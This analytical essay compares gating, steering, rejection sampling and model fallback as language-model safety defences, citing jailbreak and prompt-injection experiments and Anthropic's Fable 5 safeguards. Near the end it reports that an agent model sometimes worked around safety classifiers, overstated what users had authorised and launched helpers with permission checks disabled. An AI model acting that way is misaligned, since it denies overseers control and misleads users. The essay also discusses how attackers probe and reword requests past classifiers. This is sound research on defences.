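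| Steering, best of several draws | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.52 | 3.29 |

Ranking can only select from what the model already writes. GPT-2 seldom wrote about the chosen topic without steering, so ranking helped little and steering helped a lot. On sentiment, where suitable texts were more common, the two methods did equally well. Redrawing after a successful jailbreak has the same limitation as ranking, because few of the drafts are harmless.

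*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared PPLM with rejection sampling on toxic language in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The filter drew up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score, so it never refused. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

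| | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| Filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 3% | 23% |

The filter did far better than PPLM. It needed at most four draws, while PPLM ran 15 rounds of updates for every token. PPLM was so slow that the researchers tested it on only a tenth of the prompts.

These percentages come from an automated scorer, Perspective API, which may favour the filter. Both the scorer and the filter's classifier were trained on online comments, so they may make the same mistakes. The scorer's correlation with human ratings was 0.49 for the undefended model, 0.59 with PPLM and 0.35 with the filter. Human raters confirmed that the defences reduced toxicity, but they found that most texts the scorer still rated as very toxic after strong filtering were harmless.

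Many of those false alarms mentioned minority groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces this to training data in which African-American English and words such as "gay" or "Muslim" appear disproportionately in texts labelled toxic. Detoxified models became worse at predicting text with those features. Welbl and colleagues found the same when they removed toxic documents from a model's training data. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose more for text about women than about men, and more for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English.

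Their filter on finished text seemed much less harmful, raising the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 per token for every group. But they also proved that loss can hardly detect this kind of harm. Suppose the filter passes texts about actresses with probability ε whenever the model draws one. Each such text keeps at least a share ε of its original probability, so for a text of n tokens

rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

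With ε = 0.05 and a sentence of 30 tokens, the limit is 0.10. A filter could therefore reject 95% of sentences about actresses and still cause a rise no larger than the ones the researchers measured. Counting rejections separately for each group would reveal the problem directly.

### One classifier for both defences

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, used the same classifier for gating and steering, which removed one major difference between the two approaches. The classifier defines a safe region among the model's activations. This region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a cube but in thousands of dimensions. When the activations leave the region, gating returns a refusal and steering moves them back inside.

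The classifier first takes the activations h of the newest token at layer 20 and encodes them as 16,384 numbers, f(h), replacing negative values with zero. It then checks K linear limits, one for each side of the polytope:

φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K

Each φₖ is a list of learned weights, and each ξₖ is a learned threshold. A token counts as safe only if it meets every limit.

Training treats the two kinds of example differently. A safe token adds to the loss for every limit that it breaks or barely meets:

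Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ · f(h) − ξₖ)

Here κ is a safety margin. An unsafe token has to break only one limit, z, by the same margin:

max(0, κ − φ_z · f(h) + ξ_z)

The software assigns unsafe examples to different limits so that each limit can specialise. The researchers trained the classifier on a labelled collection of harmful answers but did not give it the category labels. One limit still responded strongly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

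For the steering step, the aim is the smallest change that satisfies all the limits:

minimise |h′ − h|₁ subject to φₖ · f(h′) ≤ ξₖ for every k

The expression |h′ − h|₁ adds up the sizes of the changes to each number in h. For a simplified example with two activations, x and y, and no encoding step, suppose the limits are x ≤ 3 and x + 2y ≤ 8.

| Activation (x, y) | Limit broken | Gate | Steering |
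|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | None | Passes | Stays at (2, 1) |
| (5, 1) | First | Refuses | Moves to (3, 1) |
| (2, 4) | Second | Refuses | Moves to (2, 3) |

Unlike a fixed vector, this push varies in size and direction with the limit that the activation breaks and by how much.

The software only approximates this solution, by taking 100 gradient steps on a formula that combines the distance moved with penalties for broken limits. The formula can also reward positions deep inside the polytope. For the Qwen model, Chen and colleagues gave this reward a weight of 5,000, compared with 10 for broken limits, so steering probably pushed that model's activations well inside the boundary.

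Correcting a token this way takes far more computation than adding a vector. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the encoder has about 67 million weights. Running it forwards and backwards 100 times takes about 27 billion operations for each corrected token, roughly twice what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to generate that token. The gate runs the encoder once, which adds about 1% to the computation for generating a token.

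The gate replaces the current token with "Sorry" as soon as the activations exceed a limit. This is blocking, because the gate never samples a second answer, although Chen and colleagues call it rejection sampling.

### The results on three models

Chen and colleagues tested both defences on Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B against nine attack methods. For each model, they trained the classifier on examples of the three most effective methods, reserving one adaptive attack for testing. They measured the damage to ordinary use by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

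| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, undefended | 12.92% | 55.77% | 27.57% |
| Attack success, steered | 0.26% | 3.25% | 11.81% |
| Attack success, gated | 0.02% | 0.17% | 11.5% |
| MMLU accuracy, undefended | 45.8% | 63.4% | 52.7% |
| MMLU accuracy, steered | 45.7% | 63.3% | 52.7% |
| MMLU accuracy, gated | 44.6% | 28.5% | 51.2% |

The attack figures are averages over the nine methods. The gated averages were calculated from the published results for each attack. The same calculation gives 3.03% for steered Ministral, slightly below the researchers' own figure of 3.25%.

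The gate had the lower average attack success rate on all three models, but steering left exam accuracy almost unchanged. On Ministral, the gate cut accuracy by more than half. Chen and colleagues conclude that steering balances defence and ability better.

The Qwen averages depend almost entirely on the adaptive attack, which succeeded every time against the steered model and 90% of the time against the gated one. It accounts for 11.1 of the 11.81 percentage points with steering and 10 of the 11.5 with the gate. Without it, the average falls to 0.79% with steering and 1.73% with the gate, so steering does better. Neither defence reliably protects the model, because this known attack still succeeds at least 90% of the time.

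### From exam scores to false refusals

A false refusal is only one way to lose points on MMLU, but the scores allow a rough estimate of how often the gate fired. If the gate flagged easy and hard questions equally often, and each flagged question counted as wrong, it flagged 55% of questions on Ministral (34.9 points lost out of 63.4). If flagged questions instead scored 25%, as guessing would, the share was about 91%. Either rate would make the gate useless in a product. The same calculation gives about 3% to 6% for the other two models.

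Small differences on this exam are unreliable, though. Five other defences tested on Qwen all scored 55.4%, while the undefended model scored 52.7%. Unrelated defences are unlikely to improve a model by exactly the same amount, so the scores probably come from more than one test set-up. The collapse on Ministral is much too large for such a discrepancy to explain.

A multiple-choice exam may also underestimate how often the gate would refuse in ordinary use, because its answers can be a single letter and false flags add up over a long answer. Chen and colleagues labelled every token of a harmful answer as unsafe, including those in a harmless opening, which adds to the risk of false flags.

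The researchers also tested steering on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark on which a language model scores answers out of 10. With steering, the average score rose from 6.00 to 6.59 for Llama and from 7.26 to 8.33 for Ministral, but fell from 6.03 to 5.49 for Qwen. Steering should not make a model better at conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge's scores fluctuate. The results make severe damage to ordinary answers unlikely but do not rule out a moderate loss of quality.

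Steered Ministral often wrote incoherent text under attack. This counts as a successful defence because the text contains no usable harmful information, but it would be a poor response to a legitimate user whose question looked like an attack. A gate would at least give that user a clear refusal.

### What happens at equal false-positive rates

Chen and colleagues ran the gate with the thresholds that training had produced and did not try looser ones. On Ministral, they therefore compared steering with a gate so strict that no operator would use it. Adding a constant to every ξₖ would enlarge the polytope and reduce both false alarms and detections. The experiment does not show whether a looser gate could match steering on Ministral, which would require stopping 94% of the attacks that succeed against the undefended model while leaving exam accuracy almost intact.

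Response Check, one of the prompt-based baselines, is a looser gate that inspects the model's response. It did not lower MMLU accuracy on any of the three models, but average attack success was 2.8% on Llama, 16.9% on Ministral and 28.6% on Qwen, higher than with steering in each case. Response Check uses a different classifier from the polytope, so these results don't show how the polytope would perform with looser limits.

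A simple model shows why the setting matters so much. Let t and f be the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates, as before. Suppose steering makes a flagged harmful answer harmless with probability e and spoils a flagged harmless answer with probability d.

| | Harmful answers still shown | Harmless answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 − t | f |
| Steering | 1 − te | fd |

The gate stops every answer it flags, so with the same classifier it lets through less harm than steering, unless steering never fails. Steering's advantage is that a false alarm doesn't necessarily ruin the answer.

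The Ministral results give rough values for all four quantities. The gate let through 0.3% of the attacks that had succeeded before, so t is about 99.7%. Steering let through 5.8%, which makes e about 94.5%. If f is 55% on the exam, d is about 0.3%, because steering lost just 0.1 of 63.4 points. With so many false alarms, the low value of d matters far more than the gate's extra security.

A well-tuned production gate has far fewer false alarms. Suppose t is 95% and f is 0.05%, close to the flag rates that Anthropic measured on its own traffic. If e and d stayed the same, a gate would let through 5% of harmful answers and steering about 10%, while steering would save about five harmless answers in 10,000. The values of e and d come from one small model and could be different elsewhere, but whatever their values, steering offers less benefit when the classifier raises fewer false alarms.

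All three models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Chen and colleagues say that comprehensive robustness against attackers is beyond the scope of their work. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that a classifier too error-prone for gating can still be useful for steering.

### Why a more accurate classifier steered worse

Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network, with about as many parameters as the polytope, to classify the same activations. They then used it for steering in place of the polytope. The network classified more accurately on all three models but stopped fewer attacks. Its attack rates in the table are averages of the published results for each attack.

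| | Polytope: accuracy | Polytope: attack success | Neural network: accuracy | Neural network: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.24% | 0.26% | 97.28% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.82% | 3.25% | 92.90% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 83.96% | 11.81% | 87.56% | 16.4% |

A gate only needs its classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless activations, but steering also needs the classifier to give the right direction for changing them, which test accuracy does not measure. Suppose harmless activations lie between 0 and 2 on some scale and harmful ones between 7 and 9. One classifier flags everything above 4, and another flags everything between 6 and 10. Both are perfectly accurate on the real examples. For a harmful activation at 9, the smallest change that avoids the first classifier's flag is a move down to 4, towards the harmless examples. The smallest change that avoids the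 second's is a move up to 10, away from them. The second classifier then labels the activation safe, but the model may answer just as harmfully as before, or write nonsense.

Dathathri and colleagues warned of the same problem in 2019. Following a classifier's gradient without restraining the updates soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly scores highly. PPLM therefore penalises departures from the original model's probabilities.

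Chen and colleagues credit the geometry of their classifier, since a flat side pushes in a consistent direction. But flat sides alone were not enough on Ministral. When they removed the encoder and applied the limits to the raw activations, the average over seven attacks was 51.5%, compared with 1.7% for the full method and 47.9% with no defence. On Qwen, removing the encoder slightly improved the defence.

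The neural network may also have failed on Ministral because it barely changed the activations. On several attacks, the results were nearly identical for the polytope without its encoder and both neural networks tested, one of which had five extra layers.

| Attack on Ministral-8B | Undefended | Neural network | Larger neural network | Polytope without encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 48.3% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
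| GCG | 67.5% | 60.4% | 61.1% | 60.8% |
| UAT | 40.8% | 49.9% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Direct request | 42.8% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 21.5% |

Three different classifiers are unlikely to change a model's behaviour in such similar ways. A simpler explanation is that none of them had much effect, and that the undefended figures come from a different set-up. If the steering step followed the slope of the network's output probability, a very confident network would indeed produce very small steps. That slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. A linear limit has the same slope however far an activation lies outside it. The researchers might therefore have got better results from the neural network by adjusting the steering strength.

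### Evidence from 2026

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured false refusals directly for CAST, the method that adds a refusal vector only when a detector fires, but they did not test a gate. They ran four kinds of jailbreak against each model and counted refusals on two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and CoCoNot.

By their figures, CAST reduced successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by 17.4%. The crudest possible gate, one that blocked 17.4% of all answers at random, would achieve the same reduction. The table shows how many harmless prompts such a gate would refuse, including those the model already refuses.

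| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, undefended | 43.0% | 63.2% |
| Attack success with CAST | 35.5% | 58.9% |
| XSTest refusals, undefended | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| XSTest refusals with CAST | 28.3% | 12.6% |
| XSTest refusals with random gate | 26.4% | 15.3% |
| CoCoNot refusals, undefended | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| CoCoNot refusals with CAST | 26.2% | 13.4% |
| CoCoNot refusals with random gate | 23.5% | 15.6% |

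CAST did no better than random blocking on Llama and only slightly better on Qwen. Any safety classifier that is more likely to flag a harmful answer than a harmless one would beat random blocking. However, the figures come from single runs by researchers promoting a rival method. CAST's results also vary between experiments. It lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 74.4% to 58.0% here, but almost to zero in the previous section.

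Their rival method, HARC, fine-tunes the model to link recognising harm with refusing. It reduced average attack success to 9.2% on Llama and 13.3% on Qwen, and the XSTest refusal rates were 3.5% and 2.6% respectively. A developer who can retrain the model may therefore get better results from HARC than from steering with CAST.

Chua and colleagues also found a reason the timing of the check matters. They measured how strongly successful jailbreaks activated two directions inside the model, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed at least one of these signals while the model read the prompt, but both were strong once it began writing the harmful answer. The researchers argue that by then the model was too committed to its answer for the refusal signal to change it. Steering that decides once, from the prompt, can miss such an attack. A classifier that reads activations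 during the answer has another chance to detect it, and a gate can then simply stop the text. That chance is lower for requests disguised as programming tasks, which produced only moderate signals even during the answer.

*CounterSteer* (2026) compares steering with filters and other defences against prompt injection. It tests every defence on the same 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, and measures the filters' false positives as the share of harmless tool messages they delete.

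On the model gpt-oss-20b, steering reduced successful attacks from 48.3% to 9.1% of 176 usable cases. It prevented 70 attacks and made one succeed that had failed without it. CachePrune, another defence in the comparison, reduced the rate to 21.6%, preventing 55 attacks and making eight others succeed. With no attack present, the steered agent completed 90.6% as many tasks as the undefended one, compared with 88.7% for CachePrune. Counting only refusals could miss this drop in completed tasks.

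## What users get when a gate fires in a deployed product

Users of a commercial model mostly care what they receive after a flag and whether the company tells them about it. In the original design of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, some subjects had a gate with a visible fallback, while for another Anthropic planned hidden interventions that could include steering.

### Falling back to a weaker model

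Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and told the user each time. It rerouted most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they looked dangerous.

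What happens after a flag also depends on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic describes these arrangements:

| Route to Fable 5 | After a flag |
|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus answers, and the user sees which model replied |
| Developer interface (API), default setting | The system blocks the request and returns a category of reason |
| API with fallback switched on | A model chosen in advance answers, and the response records the switch |
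| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus answers, and the developer cannot turn this off |

The same flag triggers fallback for someone using the app but results in a block for a developer who has neither switched on fallback nor written code to retry.

Fallback protects less than refusal does, because the second model may also help an attacker. In Anthropic's tests on cyberattack tasks, Fable 5 made no progress with blocking. With fallback, it performs about as well as Opus 4.8, so the gate limits an attacker to the help that Opus 4.8 would give anyway.

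This changes where the threshold should be. In Ball and Haupt's calculation, an answer with probability p of being harmful is worth u − p if shown, and blocking a harmless answer costs λ. Suppose instead that a weaker model replies, that its answer is worth u₂ to the user, and that it does a fraction k of the harm. Fallback is then worth u₂ − kp, and the two options break even at

p = (u − u₂) / (1 − k)

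With u and λ both at 0.1, blocking a request makes sense when the probability of harm is above 0.18. If the operator can instead fall back to a weaker model whose answer is worth 0.08 and does a fifth of the harm (k = 0.2), falling back makes sense above 0.025. An operator with a good fallback model should therefore flag far more requests than one that can only refuse. This no longer holds if the fallback model is nearly as dangerous as the first. At k = 0.9, the threshold for falling back rises to 0.2.

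### Harmless requests caught at launch

Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the share of sessions with any fallback at less than 5% on average. Complaints started within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though it got a normal answer later that week. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) quotes a security researcher whose rejected requests included reading a blog post. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently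 joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anecdotes cannot establish an error rate, and the protein question may not have been a classifier error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier that flagged a question about protein was doing roughly what its policy required, so the remedy was to narrow the policy.

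The 5% figure is per session, so it also cannot be compared directly with the per-query rates from earlier Anthropic gates, such as the 0.050% in the shadow trial. Longer sessions are more likely to contain a flag. If flags are independent, a 5% rate per session corresponds to the following rates per query.

| Queries per session | Flag rate per query |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 50 | 0.10% |
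| 100 | 0.05% |

At 100 queries per session, 5% of sessions would match the shadow trial exactly. But flags tend to cluster by subject. If one session in 20 is about biology and every query in it triggers a flag, the per-query rate is 5%, provided all sessions are the same length. The published figure fits either case. It also includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate.

An average over sessions also reveals little about particular kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluators whose fallback rates differed widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on one of them, ProgramBench. The testers could not readily tell which model they were measuring. If a share c of a benchmark's questions falls back, the overall score is

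score = (1 − c) · Fable's score on the questions it answers + c · Opus's score on the rest

On ProgramBench, where c was 1, a score published under Fable's name would have belonged entirely to the fallback model.

### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic treated a fourth subject differently. The original system card described limits on requests for help with frontier language model development, such as building pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure or specialised chips. Anthropic revised the passage on 11 June, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the first version. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They would make its help less effective through methods such as these:

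- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to the user's request.
- Steering vectors change the model's activations while it writes.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often an add-on that software can switch on for selected requests.

The card did not specify which method Anthropic would apply to which request. All three methods can produce an answer that looks ordinary but is worse than the model could have given. They were meant to make the help less effective, whereas the lost accuracy in the steering experiments described earlier was an unwanted side effect.

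Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If together they sent 0.1% of traffic and received all the interventions, 30% of their requests would be affected.

Anthropic said it restricted this work because recent models can speed up their own development and because its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. In the revised card, Anthropic adds that it worries about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, although it remains unsure how severe that risk is.

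Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed instead that the leading laboratory stop using its top model for frontier research and let others use it. Howard and Anthropic disagree about whether the main danger is the pace of the leading laboratory, which his proposal addresses, or the carelessness of those catching up, which Anthropic's restriction addresses. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, complained that the limits would also hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

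Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI. The same article reports that critics feared the restrictions, especially their secrecy, would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing public-interest AI research. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told his followers the policy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly.

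The effect on trust depends on who the user is. Suppose 5% of answers are poor when the safeguard doesn't intervene and 80% are poor when it does. If it affects 0.03% of requests, the chance that it caused a given poor answer is about 0.5%. For an organisation with 30% of its requests affected, the chance is 87%. Most customers would have little reason to suspect the safeguard, but an AI researcher could no longer treat a poor answer as evidence about the model.

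Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic gave in to the complaint about secrecy. Flagged requests on frontier development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

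### Whether hiding a safeguard makes it more precise

In the same announcement, which Willison quotes, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which would let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. When it made the limits visible, the company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

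The first part of the argument is sound. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. An attacker who sees every flag knows at once whether a request has passed, and can keep rewording until one does. The chance of success within 50 attempts is 92%. To reduce it to 10%, the operator would need a true-positive rate of about 99.8%, which with the same classifier means a lower threshold and more false positives.

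Anthropic's own tests of the visible safeguards include this kind of probing. In one, an automated attacker has 400 turns to complete a cyberattack task and can rewind or restart after each block. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than its earlier generally available models. Outside testers in a bug-bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Visible safeguards can therefore withstand considerable probing, but Fable 5's were deliberately broad, and the tests do not show how many of the false positives were necessary.

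Hiding the safeguard is a weaker defence than Anthropic's explanation implies, because a developer can test the answers. Suppose full-strength code passes a developer's test 80% of the time and weakened code passes 50% of the time. The developer collects 20 answers to similar requests and concludes that they are at full strength if at least 14 pass. This gives the right verdict more than 90% of the time in either case. The developer needs about 20 answers to learn what a visible flag would reveal in one, but this is little extra work for an organisation training frontier models, which has to test its code anyway.

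Anthropic could make the weakening harder to detect by making it milder. If weakened code passed 70% of the time instead of 50%, a developer would need hundreds of answers to detect the difference with similar confidence. But code that works nearly as well would also do little to slow the developer down. Because Anthropic had announced that the limits existed, the organisations it most wanted to stop knew to check, while wrongly flagged students and academics were less likely to.

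An operator can also make probing harder, without deceiving anyone, by investigating accounts that collect many flags. An attacker facing the 95% classifier collects 19 flags on average before the first success, while an ordinary customer with a false-flag rate of 0.05% would need about 38,000 queries to collect as many. Anthropic keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Investigating flagged accounts works less well if attackers use many accounts, and it requires care with specialists, whose harmless work triggers more flags.

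Hidden safeguards also make false positives harder to correct. The person who asked about protein saw the downgrade and could report it publicly. Someone whose answer about chip design was weakened without notice might blame the model or their own prompt, and Anthropic would have to find the error through its own monitoring. That makes it difficult for anyone outside the company to check a claim of very few false positives.

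Secrecy gives some temporary protection against probing, but it is least effective against capable developers and shifts the harm from errors onto users who cannot detect them. It is unclear how much precision Anthropic gave up by making the limits visible. The revised card still describes the classifiers as narrowly targeted at frontier development, but it drops the 0.03% estimate without giving a new one.

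### What changed after the launch

False flags did not fall steadily. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When it restored Fable 5, it added a new classifier, which it acknowledged flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

The clearest improvement came in biology, where an update Anthropic announced on 7 August reduced fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

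Anthropic also reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either good or harmful ends). If so, most of the requests behind the 85% fall in biology fallbacks were ones that Anthropic now considers acceptable for Fable 5. By that standard, more than four in five biology fallbacks at launch may have been unnecessary. The 85% is a relative change from an unknown rate, so the new rate is also unknown.

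Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and revised ones for cybersecurity. It allows users to search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. To measure false positives, the company sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model select the sessions it judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The comparison depends on the language model's judgement, and users can lie about their purpose.

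According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5's flagged cybersecurity requests also go to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5's do.

Anthropic has defined "false positive" in two ways, so readers comparing these reports need to check which definition applies. In its account of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution, Anthropic counts a harmless request in that band as a false positive. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the margin because Anthropic intended to block them. If a classifier blocks 100 harmless requests, 80 of them inside the margin, the first definition gives 100 false positives and the second gives 20. Under the second definition, a company could report fewer false positives by widening the margin.

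Verifying users may be a better remedy for specialists. Anthropic offers verified life scientists less restrictive biology safeguards and has a similar programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI reroutes some flagged cybersecurity requests to a less capable model and gives verified security professionals wider access. Harmful requests should be much rarer among verified users, so a larger share of the flags on their requests would be false. The operator can therefore relax the gate for them at little risk, if attackers cannot easily pass the checks or take over a verified account.

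Gates can also affect how an AI agent behaves during long, unsupervised tasks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or malfunctioning permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. It also launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model's aim was to finish the user's task. Still, an agent may try to get round a false flag that a person would notice and report.

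### Training the model to give a limited answer

Fallback still treats a request as either acceptable or not. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a method that trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. Earlier refusal training taught models to comply or refuse based largely on the apparent intent of the request. That works badly for dual-use questions, because a student and an attacker could use the same words and the danger depends on how detailed the answer is.

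Safe completions move the judgement from the request to the answer. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h · s

The following values are invented for a question about igniting a firework.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Exact materials and electrical settings | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
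| General principles, safety standards and advice to use a licensed professional | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The reward is the two scores multiplied together, so an answer needs to do reasonably well on both. A bare refusal therefore gets little reward, unlike under Ball and Haupt's scheme, which rewards avoiding the threshold.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it trained this way, was more helpful than o3, an earlier model with refusal training, and safer on dual-use prompts, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Because the two models differ in many other ways, OpenAI also ran controlled experiments that varied the safety training, and found the same pattern. These are OpenAI's own results, on models now more than a year old.

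A user with an innocent question about fireworks would probably prefer the third answer to a refusal. But a safe completion, unlike a fallback notice, doesn't necessarily reveal how much the model left out, so a developer who adopts the method still has to decide whether the model should tell the user that it is withholding something. The developer also still needs a gate, because the model can still give a harmful answer, and a user can split a request into harmless-looking parts and combine the limited answers into a complete one.
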